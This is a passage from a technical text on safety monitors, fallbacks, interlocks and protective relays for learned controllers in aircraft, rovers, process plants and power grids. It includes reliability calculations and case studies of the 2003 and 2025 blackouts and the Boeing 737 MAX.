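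The plant stays safe even if both the controller and the planner are faulty, provided that the first stored plan is safe and the checker never accepts an unsafe one. After the plant executes one command of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is still safe, so a safe plan is always available. Mehmood and colleagues also proved that the checker never interferes if every proposed command is recoverable, the planner finds a plan whenever one exists, and the checker accepts every safe plan.

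They tested the idea on simulated F-16 aircraft that start on a circle and fly towards its centre. The planner was built around the ACAS Xu networks, which can steer aircraft into collisions. With three aircraft and no checker, two passed 175 feet apart, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the checker set to require 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, with a minimum distance of 1,500.5 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but made wide detours, keeping the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. The checker let them pass within 1,600 feet of each other, so they could fly straighter.

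The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system made a decision every two seconds. One processor handling 15 aircraft in turn could simulate only about seven seconds ahead between decisions, while the aircraft took almost a minute to reach the centre. A real system would need several processors or a simpler model. Slow checks don't cause collisions, because the aircraft follow the stored plan in the meantime, but they keep the learned controller from being used.

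The checker must correctly identify which end states are safe forever. In a second test, 12 simulated robots crossed a circle and kept at least 1.724 units apart, just above the required 1.7, and the checker rejected ten proposals. But that checker accepts a plan if the robots' straight paths from the end state don't cross. Two robots heading towards each other on parallel paths half a unit apart would pass this check and then come much too close. The aircraft checker avoids the problem by requiring the distance between every pair to be growing, because two aircraft that are moving apart never get closer again if they fly straight at constant speed.

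*SCRAMPPI* (2026) applies a similar check to a planner that averages many sampled plans. The average of two safe plans can be unsafe, for example if one passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right. The method therefore checks the averaged command separately, and if that command fails, tries the first command of the best single plan.

The four designs suit different plants:

| Design | What engineers must supply | Best suited to |
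|---|---|---|
| Switching | A verified fallback and its recoverable states | Plants with a simple safe response, such as braking |
| Barrier filter | A valid barrier function | Plants where abrupt changes cause wear or discomfort |
| Shield | A finite model of the plant | Learning by trial and error with a few possible actions |
| Black-Box Simplex | A fast, accurate simulator and end states that are safe forever | Plants for which nobody can verify a good fallback |

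### Evidence from a fighter aircraft and a rover

The best-known system of this kind, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises human pilots and has flown on F-16s since 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain plus a buffer. If the path would meet the ground, the system takes over and performs the manoeuvre.

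Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot fainted in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Much of the design work went into keeping the system from intervening needlessly. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an intervention would not annoy pilots if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the manoeuvre could still clear the ground.

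Auto GCAS does not intervene if a subsystem it relies on has failed. That is sensible when a trained pilot is flying, but it would leave an unverified learned controller without supervision. If the monitor for a learned controller fails, the system should switch to the fallback, provided the fallback can still work safely.

Nesti and colleagues tested a learned controller on a small rover driving along a 20-metre corridor. A laser scanner measures the distance to obstacles ahead and to the sides. As an obstacle gets closer, the fallback first limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops the rover until a person restarts it. The researchers set the distance that triggers each step by experiment, because the wheels slip on the smooth floor.

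The rover stopped in time when they drove it toward a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 m/s. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop command came within 0.1 seconds. They also simulated a cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved, but the speed limits kept it under control, and it finished the course without a collision.

These were a few demonstrations on one floor, so they show that the design works but not how often it would fail. The side distances also depend partly on an assumption about the learned controller. Nesti and colleagues kept them short to avoid needless stops in the narrow corridor, reasoning that the network never commands more than 1 m/s. The simulated attack broke that assumption, so a monitor's margins should hold for any command the motors can carry out.

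### Acting too late

A monitor that checks only the current state can switch to the fallback too late, because the next command may take the plant out of the recoverable region in one step. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the pendulum's monitor should predict the next state. They left the prediction out because computing time was limited and because the region they use is much smaller than the true recoverable one. This caused no trouble in their experiments, but without the prediction the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

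The remedy is to predict the worst state the plant could reach before the fallback takes effect, as the braking rule does. In *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026), the monitor switches to the fallback when the current safety certificate will expire within one sampling interval. Engineers check in advance that the fallback can take over from every state in which a switch might occur. The method assumes that switching is instantaneous, so on a real machine the monitor needs to act earlier, by the time the switch takes.

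### Handing control back

If the learned controller caused the problem, it may cause it again as soon as it regains control. The system then switches rapidly back and forth, which wears out actuators and can make the plant unstable. Nesti and colleagues prevent this by using separate thresholds for leaving and returning. The pendulum's fallback takes over when the instability index reaches 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1. Because the index grows with the square of the deviation, the pendulum must return to within about a third of the distance from balance to the edge.

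A stricter remedy is a latch, which keeps the fallback in control until a person or a separate condition releases it. However, a latching shield can take over as soon as a fault appears, even when the learned controller could have recovered from it. In simulation, the adaptive spacecraft controller in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's direction and were within the range it had trained on.

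Shojaei gives the learned controller a deadline to recover, and the shield takes over if the controller misses it. Conformal prediction can set this deadline from recorded recovery times, just as it can bound a camera's error. With 199 recorded recoveries and an accepted 5% rate of missed deadlines, the deadline is the 190th shortest time. At least 95% of similar recoveries will then finish in time. In Shojaei's tests, the learned controller stayed in charge 94.5% of the time, and the shield still caught the cases where it did not recover.

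The deadline limits needless interventions, but waiting for it may not be safe. If the deadline is 12 seconds and the fallback could still save the spacecraft after 30, the shield can safely wait. If the fallback has to act within 8 seconds, the shield must step in by then, even though it will interrupt some recoveries that would have succeeded. The 95% figure applies only to faults like those in the recorded runs. A retrained version of the controller recovered in only 57% to 67% of cases outside its training range.

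### Fallbacks with no safe state to reach

Some plants can't simply stop, and even a car is in danger if it stops on a railway crossing. Some systems have a last resort that nobody has shown to be safe. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a system for automated driving, checks each recovery manoeuvre before using it. If none passes, it brakes cautiously, but this braking doesn't have to pass the same check. Braking is probably the best choice at that point, but it has no safety guarantee.

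The remedy is to find a safe state first and then reject any command that would make it unreachable. The safe state can involve motion, such as an aeroplane circling in clear airspace or a spacecraft coasting in an orbit that avoids nearby objects. The plan for reaching it must also have a fixed deadline. *SCRAMPPI* counts down the time left for a recovery, because restarting the clock at each update could delay reaching safety indefinitely.

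Several monitors can also require incompatible responses. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. One experimental system deals with the most dangerous problem first, as a pilot would, and so may let the aircraft cross the boundary. A combined monitor could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both the ground and the boundary. It costs more to develop, but this is worthwhile if the boundary protects a crowd.

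### Too much caution and too much reliance

A monitor that always uses worst-case conditions can remove the benefit of the learned controller. If the car's monitor always uses wet-road braking of 3 m/s², it brakes at 73 m even on dry roads, where 39 m would be enough. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) proposes estimating the current conditions and computing the recoverable states for those conditions only. The system can also keep several fallbacks ready. It accepts a command if any of them could recover from it, and it prefers the fallback that would recover fastest.

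This gives the learned controller more freedom, but the safety argument then depends on the estimate. The estimate must also remain valid until the recovery is complete, so grip measured on dry asphalt can't be used for a recovery that continues onto an icy bridge.

The opposite problem arises when a learned controller trains with a filter in place. If the filter always corrects dangerous commands without a penalty to the controller, training does not discourage them. A controller rewarded for speed may learn to accelerate towards every obstacle and rely on the filter to brake. Hobbs and colleagues say that how best to include run-time assurance in training is still an open question, and that run-time assurance should not replace all confidence in the main controller.

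Frequent interventions also weaken the protection. Suppose a fallback fails once in 10,000 uses. If the plant needs it once a month, it fails about once in 830 years, but if the plant needs it every minute, it fails about once a week. Engineers can discourage this reliance by penalizing the controller during training in proportion to how much the filter changes its commands. They should then test the controller in a simulator with the filter switched off and count the violations. During operation, a rise in interventions is a sign that the controller or its surroundings have changed.

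### Shared sensors and hardware

The rover's learned controller and its monitor use the same laser scanner. If the scanner fails to detect a glass door, the network drives the rover towards it and the monitor does not trigger a stop. The guarantee requires the monitor to have the true state, and no switching rule can compensate for an obstacle that is missing from the scanner's data.

The best remedy is a separate sensor of a different type, such as ultrasound to detect glass. The monitor can also check that new readings keep arriving, that each value is physically possible, and that the distance to a wall shrinks as fast as the wheel speed implies. Auto GCAS needs such checks because a wrong attitude reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. If the readings disagree, the fallback must not depend on the suspect sensor.

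The network, the monitor and the fallback can also fail together if they share a computer. Nesti and colleagues run all three on a single chip, which saves space and power on a small machine. A program called a hypervisor gives the network and the safety functions separate memory and processor cores, so a crash or a cyberattack on the network's side should not reach the monitor. But if the chip loses power, all three stop, and only protection that doesn't need the chip, such as a hard-wired shutdown, can still act.

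## Interlocks, emergency shutdowns and protective relays

Most dangerous plants have some protection that works without the controller's computer, and such protection was in use before computers existed. An interlock blocks an action or shuts equipment down when a measurement crosses a limit. An emergency shutdown system does the same for a whole plant, and a protective relay opens a circuit breaker when current, voltage or frequency crosses a setting. These devices are simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly.

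### Separate from sensor to valve

Suppose a learned controller heats a vessel by adjusting a steam valve, and the vessel becomes dangerous above 160°C. An independent interlock has its own temperature sensor, a simple logic unit that compares the reading with a trip setting, and a second valve in the steam pipe. A spring closes this second valve if the logic unit trips or loses power. After that, the controller cannot add heat, even by fully opening its own valve.

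The trip setting must allow for delays, as the monitor's braking rule did for the car. Suppose full steam heats the vessel by at most 0.5°C per second, the sensor lags by 8 seconds, and the valve takes 4 seconds to close. The temperature can then rise by up to 6°C after it passes the setting. A setting of 150°C therefore keeps the vessel at or below 156°C and leaves 4°C for sensor error. This bound holds for every command the controller can issue, but not if a chemical reaction in the vessel starts to produce heat.

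The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standards for such systems. IEC 61508 covers all industries, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reproduces the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, which the IEC has since revised. That edition requires the ordinary control system to be separate enough that it can't compromise the safety functions. For example, if a controller and an interlock share a temperature sensor that sticks at 120°C, the controller keeps adding steam and the interlock never trips, so a single fault both creates the danger and disables the protection. The standard permits this kind of sharing only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

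Running a learned controller on the same computer as a safety function creates a similar problem. Any software that could interfere with a safety function must meet the same requirements as that function. A learned controller would have great difficulty meeting them because, as Fink and colleagues point out, IEC 61511 does not cover the use of neural networks for safety functions.

Unless the plant's safety specification states otherwise, the standard also requires a tripped system to stay tripped until someone resets it, and staff to have an emergency stop that bypasses the logic unit. It notes that some plants are safe only under continuous control.

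### How often protection fails

A protection function normally does nothing, so it can fail without anyone noticing. A steam valve that should close when a vessel overheats might be stuck open for months before it is needed. Engineers look for such faults with proof tests, in which they trigger the function and check that it acts. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the function doesn't act when needed, averaged over the time between tests.

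The IEC standards define four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions, with one scale for functions the plant rarely needs and another for functions it needs often or continuously.

| SIL | Rare demands: average PFD | Frequent demands: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
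| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose that the sensor, logic unit and valve together have a rate of dangerous undetected failures of $\lambda = 2 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, or about one in 57 years. Staff test them once a year, so $T = 8{,}760$ hours. At a time $t$ after a test, the chance that the function has failed is about $\lambda t$. Averaging this over the year gives

$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2} = \frac{2\times10^{-6} \times 8{,}760}{2} \approx 8.8\times10^{-3},$$

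which is in the SIL 2 band. Testing every month would reduce the PFD to about $7.3\times10^{-4}$, in the SIL 3 band. In practice, tests miss some faults, and careless work during a test can introduce new ones. The standards also set requirements for the design and the software, so a good PFD isn't enough by itself to earn a SIL.

A second complete channel, with either channel able to cut off the steam, seems to help far more. If the two fail independently, the chance that both have failed by time $t$ is $(\lambda t)^2$, and the average over the year is

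$$\frac{(\lambda T)^2}{3} \approx 1.0\times10^{-4}.$$

This is 86 times better than one channel, but real channels don't fail independently. They may come from the same faulty batch, or the same technician may have calibrated both wrongly. If a fraction $\beta$ of failures disables both channels at once, then

$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\big((1-\beta)\lambda T\big)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda T}{2}.$$

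With $\beta = 10\%$, the first term is $0.8\times10^{-4}$ and the second is $8.8\times10^{-4}$, totalling about $9.6\times10^{-4}$. The second channel now lowers the PFD by a factor of only nine, and shared failures account for over 90% of the remaining risk. A third identical channel would lower the PFD only to about $8.8\times10^{-4}$, whereas halving $\beta$ would lower it to $5.3\times10^{-4}$. A different type of sensor, a separate pipe connection or a second technician is therefore usually a better use of money than another copy of the same equipment. Part 6 of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) gives a method for including shared hardware failures in the calculation.

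A single cause can also disable quite different devices. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, engineers should consider whether the material that plugs a relief valve could also plug the shutdown system's sensors.

These calculations don't cover design mistakes. The standard distinguishes random hardware failures, which have rates engineers can estimate, from systematic failures such as a software bug or a wrong setting. If someone enters a trip setting of 170°C for a vessel that becomes dangerous at 160°C, every channel fails on every demand, whatever the calculated PFD. Hardware failure rates also don't account for deliberate tampering, and attackers have broken into the safety system of an industrial plant.

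### Missed trips and spurious trips

A spurious trip is a protective action that the plant didn't need. Adding channels can make spurious trips more or less common, depending on how many must agree. An "M out of N" system acts when at least M of its N channels signal a trip. The table uses the same yearly test and failure rate as before. It also assumes that each channel gives a false trip signal once in ten years on average, that 10% of these signals affect all channels, and that staff repair a faulty channel within a day.

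| Arrangement | Average PFD | Band | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 | Once in 10 years |
| One out of two | 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 | Once in 5 years |
| Two out of two | 1.7 × 10⁻² | SIL 1 | Once in 100 years |
| Two out of three | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 | Once in 100 years |

Two-out-of-three voting is popular because one faulty channel can neither stop the plant nor prevent a trip. It also lets staff test one channel while the plant runs, although they must decide whether a trip during the test should require one or both of the remaining channels. Without shared failures, its PFD would be $3.1\times10^{-4}$, which is within the SIL 3 band.

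Besides interrupting production, a spurious trip puts many plants under extra stress during shutdown and restart, and staff may switch off an interlock that keeps tripping for no reason. The Bureau of Indian Standards text therefore requires engineers to specify the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips. Engineers must also state when staff may bypass a safety function and how staff will restore it.

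A learned controller can make spurious trips much more common without doing anything dangerous, by running the plant closer to its limit to save money. Suppose the vessel has three sensors and two-out-of-three voting, with the trip setting still at 150°C. Each sensor gives one reading per second, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1°C. If the controller holds the vessel at 145°C, errors alone would cause a trip less than once in 100,000 years. At 146°C they would cause one about every ten years, at 147°C about every two days, and at 148°C about every 11 minutes. Real errors often last longer than a second, so the actual figures would differ, but the frequency would still rise steeply. Requiring the high readings to persist for several seconds reduces spurious trips, but engineers have to add that delay to the temperature calculation.

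### How the controller affects the accident rate

Like a software fallback, independent protection fails more often when the controller causes more demands for it. With $d$ demands a year, and as long as demands are rare, the expected number of accidents per year is

$$h \approx d \times \text{PFD}.$$

For the single channel, 0.1 demands a year gives about $9\times10^{-4}$ accidents a year, or one in over 1,100 years. But at 100 demands a year the same formula predicts 0.88 accidents a year, which is impossible for protection that fails only once in 57 years. An accident requires the protection to fail first, so the accident rate can't exceed the rate of dangerous undetected failures, as a blog post by Analog Devices explains. If demands arrive at random and staff repair the protection after every accident, the rate is

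$$h = \lambda\left(1 - \frac{1-e^{-dT}}{dT}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 0.0175$ per year and $T$ equal to one year, the results are:

| Demands per year | $d \times$ PFD | Accidents per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00088 | 0.00085 | 1,180 years |
| 1 | 0.0088 | 0.0064 | 155 years |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.016 | 63 years |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.017 | 58 years |

A controller that triggers the protection ten times a year instead of once in ten years therefore makes accidents nearly 19 times as frequent, with the same protection. As demands become very frequent, the accident rate approaches the protection's failure rate, about 0.018 a year.

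The change can also lower the protection's rating. Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation And High* quotes an IEC 61508 definition that limits low-demand mode to one demand a year and two demands per proof test. Above either limit, engineers rate the protection by its failures per hour (Intertek, 2026), and $2\times10^{-6}$ per hour is only SIL 1. Protection that earns SIL 2 with a yearly test behind a steady controller therefore no longer qualifies for SIL 2 if an erratic controller pushes demands above these limits.

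Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, engineers also may not assume that the ordinary control system creates dangerous demands at a rate below $10^{-5}$ per hour, or about once in 11 years, unless they build it to the safety standard. A rate of 0.1 demands a year is therefore close to the most optimistic allowed. If they count the control system as a layer of protection, they may claim only that it reduces the risk by a factor of less than 10. A poor learned controller may do far worse than these rules allow engineers to claim.

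Multiplying $d$ by the PFD also assumes that demands are no more likely when the protection has failed. Suppose half the demands come during severe cold, which causes errors in the learned controller and also freezes the interlock's sensor line, raising the PFD at those times to 0.2. The accident rate is then $0.05 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.0088$, or about 0.010 a year, 12 times the simple estimate. Assessors of a learned controller should therefore check what else fails in the conditions it handles badly.

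### Protective relays

Electrical protection often has to tolerate a brief overload but act quickly on a large one. A starting motor draws several times its normal current for a few seconds, while a short circuit can destroy a cable in less time. Many overcurrent relays follow the "standard inverse" curve:

$$t = \text{TMS} \times \frac{0.14}{(I/I_s)^{0.02} - 1}.$$

Here $t$ is the time to trip in seconds, $I$ is the current and $I_s$ is the current threshold set on the relay. TMS, the time multiplier setting, lengthens or shortens the trip time at every current.

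| Current | TMS 0.1 | TMS 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| At or below the setting | Never trips | Never trips |
| 1.1 times the setting | 7.3 s | 14.7 s |
| 2 times | 1.0 s | 2.0 s |
| 5 times | 0.43 s | 0.86 s |
| 10 times | 0.30 s | 0.59 s |

The time multiplier also lets engineers coordinate several relays. Suppose one relay protects a single street and another protects the whole district that includes it. If both had the same settings, a short circuit in the street could black out the district. With a TMS of 0.1 for the street and 0.2 for the district, a fault at five times the setting trips the street's relay after 0.43 seconds. The district's relay would trip 0.43 seconds later, which usually gives the street's circuit breaker enough time to open first. If that breaker sticks, the district's relay still clears the fault, but more people lose power.

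### Harm that relays and interlocks don't prevent

If the relay and breaker work, no current above the setting lasts longer than the curve allows, whatever the controller does. This guarantee doesn't cover currents below the setting or harm that doesn't involve high current. For example, a robot arm can injure someone while its motor draws a normal current, and a pump can send the wrong chemical to a tank while running at a normal speed.

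Slow damage is harder to notice. If an overload relay is set to trip at 20% above a motor's rated current, a learned controller can run the motor at 15% above its rating indefinitely. Heat in the windings rises with the square of the current, so the motor produces about 32% more heat and its insulation ages faster. Training that rewards output can teach the controller to do this unless it also penalizes wear.

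A pulsed current can also avoid the time limit. At a TMS of 0.1, the relay trips after one second at twice its current setting. If a controller repeatedly drives the motor at that current for 0.8 seconds and then rests it for 0.8 seconds, a relay that resets whenever the current drops never trips. The pulses produce as much heat on average as a steady current of 1.41 times the setting, which would trip the relay in two seconds. A relay that keeps a running estimate of the motor's temperature prevents this.

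Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires engineers to list states that are safe individually but dangerous together, and gives the example of several vessels releasing gas to one flare, the stack that burns it off. A pressure interlock on each vessel can't prevent simultaneous releases. The flare needs its own limit, or an interlock must stop the vessels from venting at the same time.

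The same problem can arise across sites that have no common protection. Suppose 100,000 car chargers run the same learned software and each draws 7 kW. If a price signal makes them all stop in the same second, the grid loses 700 MW of demand. No fuse or relay at a charger would react, because each charger is well within its own limit. Preventing this requires limiting how fast the chargers' combined power can change, for example by making each one wait a random time before responding.

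### The North American blackout of 2003

Relays can also do harm when they work exactly as set. On 14 August 2003, a blackout in the northeastern United States and Ontario affected about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to Ohio, where several high-voltage lines failed after touching trees and their load moved to other lines.

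At 16:05:57 the Sammis-Star line tripped, although it had no short circuit. Its "zone 3" relay was a backup for faults on more distant lines. This type of relay divides the voltage by the current. A short circuit lowers that ratio because it lowers the voltage and raises the current, but a severe overload can lower it just as much. For example, if the voltage falls to 90% of normal and the current doubles, the ratio falls to 45% of normal. The overload on Sammis-Star lowered the ratio enough that the relay disconnected the line as it would for a distant fault.

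The trip put more load on the remaining lines, and 13 other important lines tripped in the same way in less than five minutes. All the relays operated according to their settings. The task force concluded that the relays had greatly accelerated the blackout and made it larger, but had not caused it.

A longer relay delay might have helped. Another overloaded line in the area carried 160% to 180% of its normal load for 20 minutes before it failed. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the other lines might have lasted 20 to 30 minutes, which could have given operators time to disconnect some customers and keep power on for the rest. But a relay that trips too late on a real fault can let equipment burn out. Line trips also helped that day by separating most of New England from the unstable part of the grid, and the region kept its power.

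The relays' failure rates would not have predicted these trips. A calculation that treated the 14 lines as independent would have made so many trips in five minutes look practically impossible, but the relays had the same flaw in their settings and the lines faced the same overload. Engineers needed to check how all the relays would act together under heavy load.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

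On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after a rapid rise in voltage. Relays that protected individual power plants again spread the failure, this time by disconnecting plants that were absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, so disconnecting these plants made the voltage rise further.

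Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Shortly after 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW in 48 seconds. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, estimate that this reduced absorption by about 100 megavars of reactive power. The combined effect pushed the voltage up, although each plant was following its own instructions.

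ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the investigators whom the association of European grid operators convened, lists the main events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
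| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

Just before the Granada trip, the plants there were absorbing 165 megavars, and the main grid's voltage was 417.9 kV, within its limits. But Albustami and Taha explain that the relevant relays usually measure voltage inside the plant or on its side of a transformer. Operators who watch only the main grid can therefore see normal voltages while a plant is about to disconnect.

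The voltage margins were also very small. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that Spain allowed the main grid to reach 435 kV at times, but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants were set to trip below those limits, and some tripped instantly, with no delay to let a brief peak pass.

A simplified example shows how such settings create a cascade. Suppose five plants are set to trip at 436, 437, 439, 441 and 443 kV, and each trip raises the voltage by 2 kV. If the voltage reaches 436 kV, the first plant trips and raises it to 438 kV, which trips the second. That raises it to 440 kV, which trips the third, and the cascade continues until all five have tripped. If the second plant had been set to 439 kV, the cascade would have stopped after one trip. The safety of a setting therefore depends on the neighbouring plants as well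 as on the equipment it protects.

The grid's last line of defence, which disconnects customers when the frequency falls, also worked as designed but did not help. Disconnecting customers is the right response to a shortage of power, but the original problem was high voltage, and shedding load can raise the voltage further. Operators had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, but they had to connect it manually, and the collapse was too fast for them to do so.

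Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), recommended a review of overvoltage settings to prevent incorrect disconnections. The ENTSO-E panel also called for changes to protection settings, and for generators that respond to the voltage itself. Albustami and Taha propose a tool that predicts in advance which relays would trip after each possible event and whether fast equipment could prevent those trips. In their simulations, which included a 2,000-node grid, it flagged every event that led to a second trip within the time the relays take to act. If data about a plant's relays are missing, the tool reports that it can't reach a safety conclusion. A learned controller that adjusts many plants would need this kind of check on the combined effect of its adjustments.

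### The Boeing 737 MAX

An automatic safety function can become a hazard if it acts on a false reading. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX was conventional software without machine learning. It pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. False activations led to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design.

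The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), found several faults that made each other worse when it reviewed the redesigned aircraft. MCAS relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two. If the false reading continued, MCAS issued another nose-down command five seconds after the pilot had corrected the last one and released the trim switch. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, so repeated commands could move it too far for the pilots to counteract with the control column alone. As with the phase corrections at the Proton Synchrotron, there was no limit on the total movement, only on each step.

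Maintenance also contributed to the first crash. The faulty sensor was a replacement that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly, and nobody had caught the error. A second sensor would have helped because it would probably not have had the same error. With two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but can't determine which reading is wrong. Two are enough if the aircraft can fly safely without the function. A function that must keep working after a sensor fails usually needs three, so that the two that agree can outvote the faulty one.

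Boeing changed the software to use both sensors and to allow only one activation each time the nose rises too high. It also limited the stabilizer's movement so that pilots keep enough control. A new monitor compares the commands from the two flight control computers and blocks erroneous commands. The FAA required that the aircraft be able to fly safely after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, regardless of how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

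## What testing and operating experience can show

Calculated failure rates cover hardware that wears out or breaks, but not design mistakes such as MCAS's reliance on one sensor. Running the complete machine can expose such mistakes, including ones nobody anticipated in a requirement or plant model, and it works for a controller of any size. But it takes a lot of running to support a strong claim.

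### The 3/T rule

Suppose that dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls as the rate rises. It reaches 5% when

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

If a system runs for $T$ hours without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below $3/T$ per hour. At any higher rate, fewer than one test in 20 of that length would finish without a failure. For a protection function that acts on demand, showing with the same confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below $p$ takes $n \approx 3/p$ demands without a failure, which follows from solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for $n$.

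| Claim | Failure-free evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻³ per demand | 3,000 demands |
| Below 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands |
| Below 10⁻⁵ per hour | 34 years |
| Below 10⁻⁷ per hour | 3,400 years |
| Below 10⁻⁹ per hour | 340,000 years |

Running thirty thousand demands takes a lot of work but is possible. If a realistic simulation of one demand takes ten minutes, ten simulators can finish in three weeks. A single failure raises the limit from $3/T$ to about $4.7/T$, so supporting the same claim then takes nearly 60% more testing, even if nobody changes the system.

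The last row of the table is the actual requirement for airliner systems, which must keep catastrophic failures below $10^{-9}$ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why that is reasonable. Even at that rate, a thousand aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

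### Even odds after a clean run

A confidence level describes how often a test would mislead people, but an operator usually wants to know what will happen next. Littlewood and Strigini calculated the chance that a system which has run for $T$ hours without failing will survive another $t$ hours. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts from a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the evidence. For an observer who at first finds every rate equally plausible, the updated belief has density $Te^{-\lambda T}$. Averaging the chance of survival over this belief gives

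$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; T e^{-\lambda T}\, d\lambda \;=\; \frac{T}{T+t}.$$

When $t = T$, the probability of survival is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, a controller has a 99% chance of surviving the next 10 hours, a 91% chance of surviving 100, a 50% chance of surviving 1,000 and a 9% chance of surviving 10,000. This agrees with the 3/T rule, because the same updated belief gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below $3/T$.

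An observer with good reasons to trust the system can start from a stronger belief, but most of the final confidence then comes from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the goal is a median time to failure of a million hours, and the test lasts a thousand hours. The observer essentially has to start the test already believing that the system meets the goal.

A good record with the same development method is one possible reason for such a belief. If a method has succeeded in all $n$ previous projects, and the observer had no opinion of it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is only 90% after eight successes.

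### Repairs and duplicate programs

Engineers have tried several ways to get strong evidence faster. Butler and Finelli examined the main ones for NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They used a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

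Developers could also repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure probability of a program fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the later faults would appear so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

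Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Making its average time between failures 3.7 times longer took almost 12 times as much total testing. The most frequent faults show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they saw to rule this out was to run the repaired software for a long time without trouble.

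A third idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. But independence is hard to establish. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Two neural networks trained on the same images will probably misread the same unusual scenes.

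Testing can't easily rule out such shared failures. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failure. Someone who then assumed the versions fail independently would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

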